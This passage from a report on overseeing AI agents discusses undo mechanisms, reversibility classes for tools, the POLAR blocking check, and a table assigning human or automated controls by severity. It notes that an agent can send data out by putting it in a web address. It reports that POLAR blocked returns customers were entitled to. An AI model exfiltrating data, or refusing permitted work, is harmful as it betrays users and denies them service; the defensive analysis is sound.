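A safer undo first checks whether anything has changed since the agent acted. Suppose the agent lowers a price from $40 to $4, and a colleague then sets it to $38. An instruction to restore $40 only if the price is still $4 will leave the colleague's correction alone. In the researchers' database tests, this kind of conditional undo reversed the agent's change when nobody else had touched the same row. It did nothing when somebody had, which leaves a person to resolve the conflict.

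An action's name is also not enough to classify it. In another test, reopening a closed browser tab restored the text typed into a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and a more elaborate text editor came back empty in all three. So the shop has to test the undo on its own systems.

### How well do the classes work?

Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded agent runs gives only limited support for the classes. The recordings contained 47 successful attacks, but the researchers could link only 29 to a particular action. Their "session guard" policy would have stopped all 29 of these actions for approval, compared with 18 for a simple rule requiring approval before any change. All 11 extra cases depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to send data out. An agent can do this by putting private data in the web address it requests. When the researchers treated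 these visits as ordinary reading, the guard's advantage disappeared.

People may also disagree about which class a tool belongs in. Sufi's AI-assisted review matched the draft label for 75 of 148 tools, or 50.7%. Disagreement was greatest over the "restorable" label, which matters most because it lets an agent act without asking. The review kept that label for only one of 31 tools, moving 15 to compensable, 10 to hard to recover and 5 to irreversible. For irreversible tools, it matched the draft label on 30 of 34. The review was not an independent test, because it was done by one co-author who could see the AI's suggestions. Still, a shop should demand much better evidence that its agent can perfectly undo an action than that it can't.

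The flags that come with many tools can't replace this work. They mark whether a tool only reads data or may destroy it. Waghmare and Sufi converted these flags into classes for 481 tools, and for 118 of them the class differed from the one in their own draft. Twenty tools that needed approval under the draft would not have needed it under the flags.

### Blocking whatever cannot be undone

*POLAR* describes an automated check based entirely on reversibility. Before an agent changes anything, the check searches for a series of actions that would undo the change. Each step gets a score from 0 to 1. An exact reversal scores at or near 1, a compensating action loses points for whatever it can't restore, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The series gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the check blocks the agent's action if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no way to undo the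 change.

The researchers tried this on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, using six fairly small or older AI models. It raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four models improved at the airline, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but five did worse at the retailer, where the largest drop was from 0.455 to 0.213.

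At the retailer, the check often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers are entitled to request. The researchers consider this a plausible reason for the lower scores. Even the airline result may have little to do with finding ways to reverse actions. When the researchers removed the reversal rules for the airline, so that the check blocked almost every change, the gain in a comparable test was just as large. The scores also measure whether the agent completed its task, not whether the check prevented harm.

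Waghmare and Sufi's default policy has a similar drawback, because a customer service agent that needs authorisation for every email is not much use. Reversibility affects how hard an error is to correct, but not whether the action is an error or how serious the harm would be.

### Combining severity and reversibility

In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority treats reversibility as one of several factors in how bad a failure would be, separate from how likely it is. It also warns that a change may be hard to reverse if it creates an obligation, such as a contract or a sale. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences rather than by its command. For example, cancelling a tool call doesn't remove data that someone has already copied.

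Severity is harder to judge when nobody can estimate the harm in money. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) offers two useful criteria besides reversibility: whether the effect reaches anyone other than the user, and whether the action gives somebody lasting access. Access is easy to underestimate because the shop can withdraw a supplier's permission immediately but can't undo what the supplier has already done with it.

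This table assigns controls by severity and reversibility. It is a judgement based on the evidence and calculations so far, and no experiment has tested it as a whole.

| | The shop or city can restore it exactly | It can offset it at a known cost | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor harm | Let the agent act; keep old versions; audit a sample. *Editing a draft product page* | Cap the total; add an automated check if errors are likely to go unnoticed. *A $50 refund* | Automated check; limit who can receive it. *A routine email to a customer* |
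| Serious harm | Automated check; a protected backup; a tested undo; an alarm. *Changing 5,000 prices before publication* | Automated check; a holding period; a low cap; a person for the largest cases. *A $5,000 refund* | Use a gentler action if there is one; otherwise an automated check, plus careful human review where the stakes justify it. *Closing a business account* |
| Ruin, or harm to health, home or rights | Test on a copy; a person authorises the release. *Replacing the rules for all benefit claims, before any decisions go out* | A person decides, with notice and a quick way to object. *Stopping a benefit for a family with savings* | A person decides after giving notice, or the organisation doesn't automate it. *Stopping a benefit that pays a family's rent* |

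Actions that only read data don't need a check, but the agent may need one before it later sends anything out. An action should move down a row if its errors are likely to go unnoticed, because being able to reverse an action helps little when nobody notices the error.

The table sends few actions to a person because people seem to review a small number of important requests better than a stream of minor ones. Some advisers would send more. In *AI Risk Management Needs a Better Model*, an article from the consultancy BCG, Mills, Bickford and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that uses a newly adopted model and outside data to change customers' account settings or start transactions without human approval. They consider the risk unacceptable for most organisations. Requiring approval is sensible while the error rate is unknown, but too strict as a permanent rule for $50 refunds.

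*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also considers whether a competent person has time to review the action before it is too late. If not, the organisation can either let the software act within tight limits or not automate the action. In one of the paper's examples, the software blocks a suspicious source of internet traffic, and the block expires automatically. The framework always reserves some changes for people, including changing the limits and switching off a control, so the shop's agent should not be able to raise its own refund cap.

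### Revising the table with incident data

The shop's first figures for p, d, r and C will be guesses, and its own records can replace them.

A random audit gives the error rate and shows how many errors the shop had missed. If an audit finds 20 wrong refunds and the shop already knew about 8 of them, d is about 40%. The repair records for those 8 show how much money the shop recovered and what the staff time cost, which gives r and C. Planted errors give a first estimate of s, though the agent's own errors may be harder to catch.

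Suppose the shop uses only the automated check for account closures, because adding a manager would save only $0.35 per review. It then audits 5,000 closures that the check allowed and finds 3 wrong, when it expected fewer than one. It also learns from its repair records that it notices only half of wrongful closures and recovers 60% of the harm, so L is $14,500 instead of $6,400. A manager who catches half of the remaining errors would now save 0.0006 × 0.5 × $14,500, or $4.35 per review, which is more than the $2 the review costs.

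With only three errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 570, and at the low end the review would save only about $0.90. The shop could reasonably start reviewing closures while it audits more of them, since a few months of unnecessary reviews cost less than a few wrongful closures.

Removing a check takes more evidence than adding one. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* calculates that showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 2,995 cases without an error. That figure assumes the cases are independent. If most of them involve the same pattern of fraud, they reveal little about how an AI agent handles other patterns.

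The shop will never have enough incidents to calculate a rate for the rarest and worst harms. If a failure happens once in ten years on average, any given year has about a 90% chance of passing without one, so a year without a failure is no reason to remove a control. The shop can learn more from the wrong actions its checks blocked, and from rehearsing a recovery to see whether the backup works and how long recovery takes.

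One incident can be enough to move an action to a different cell. Before April, PocketOS would have classed its web-address token as a minor risk. Once the company learned that the token could delete the customer database, it could class the token among the most dangerous permissions without needing an error rate.

Old records also stop being a good guide when the system changes. Hsu and colleagues would withdraw or narrow an agent's approval when it gets a new model, a new tool or wider permissions, or when a control is weakened, and would retest whatever the change affects. If the shop switches its agent to a new model, it needs a new audit to estimate the error rate, because the 5,000 audited closures came from the old model.
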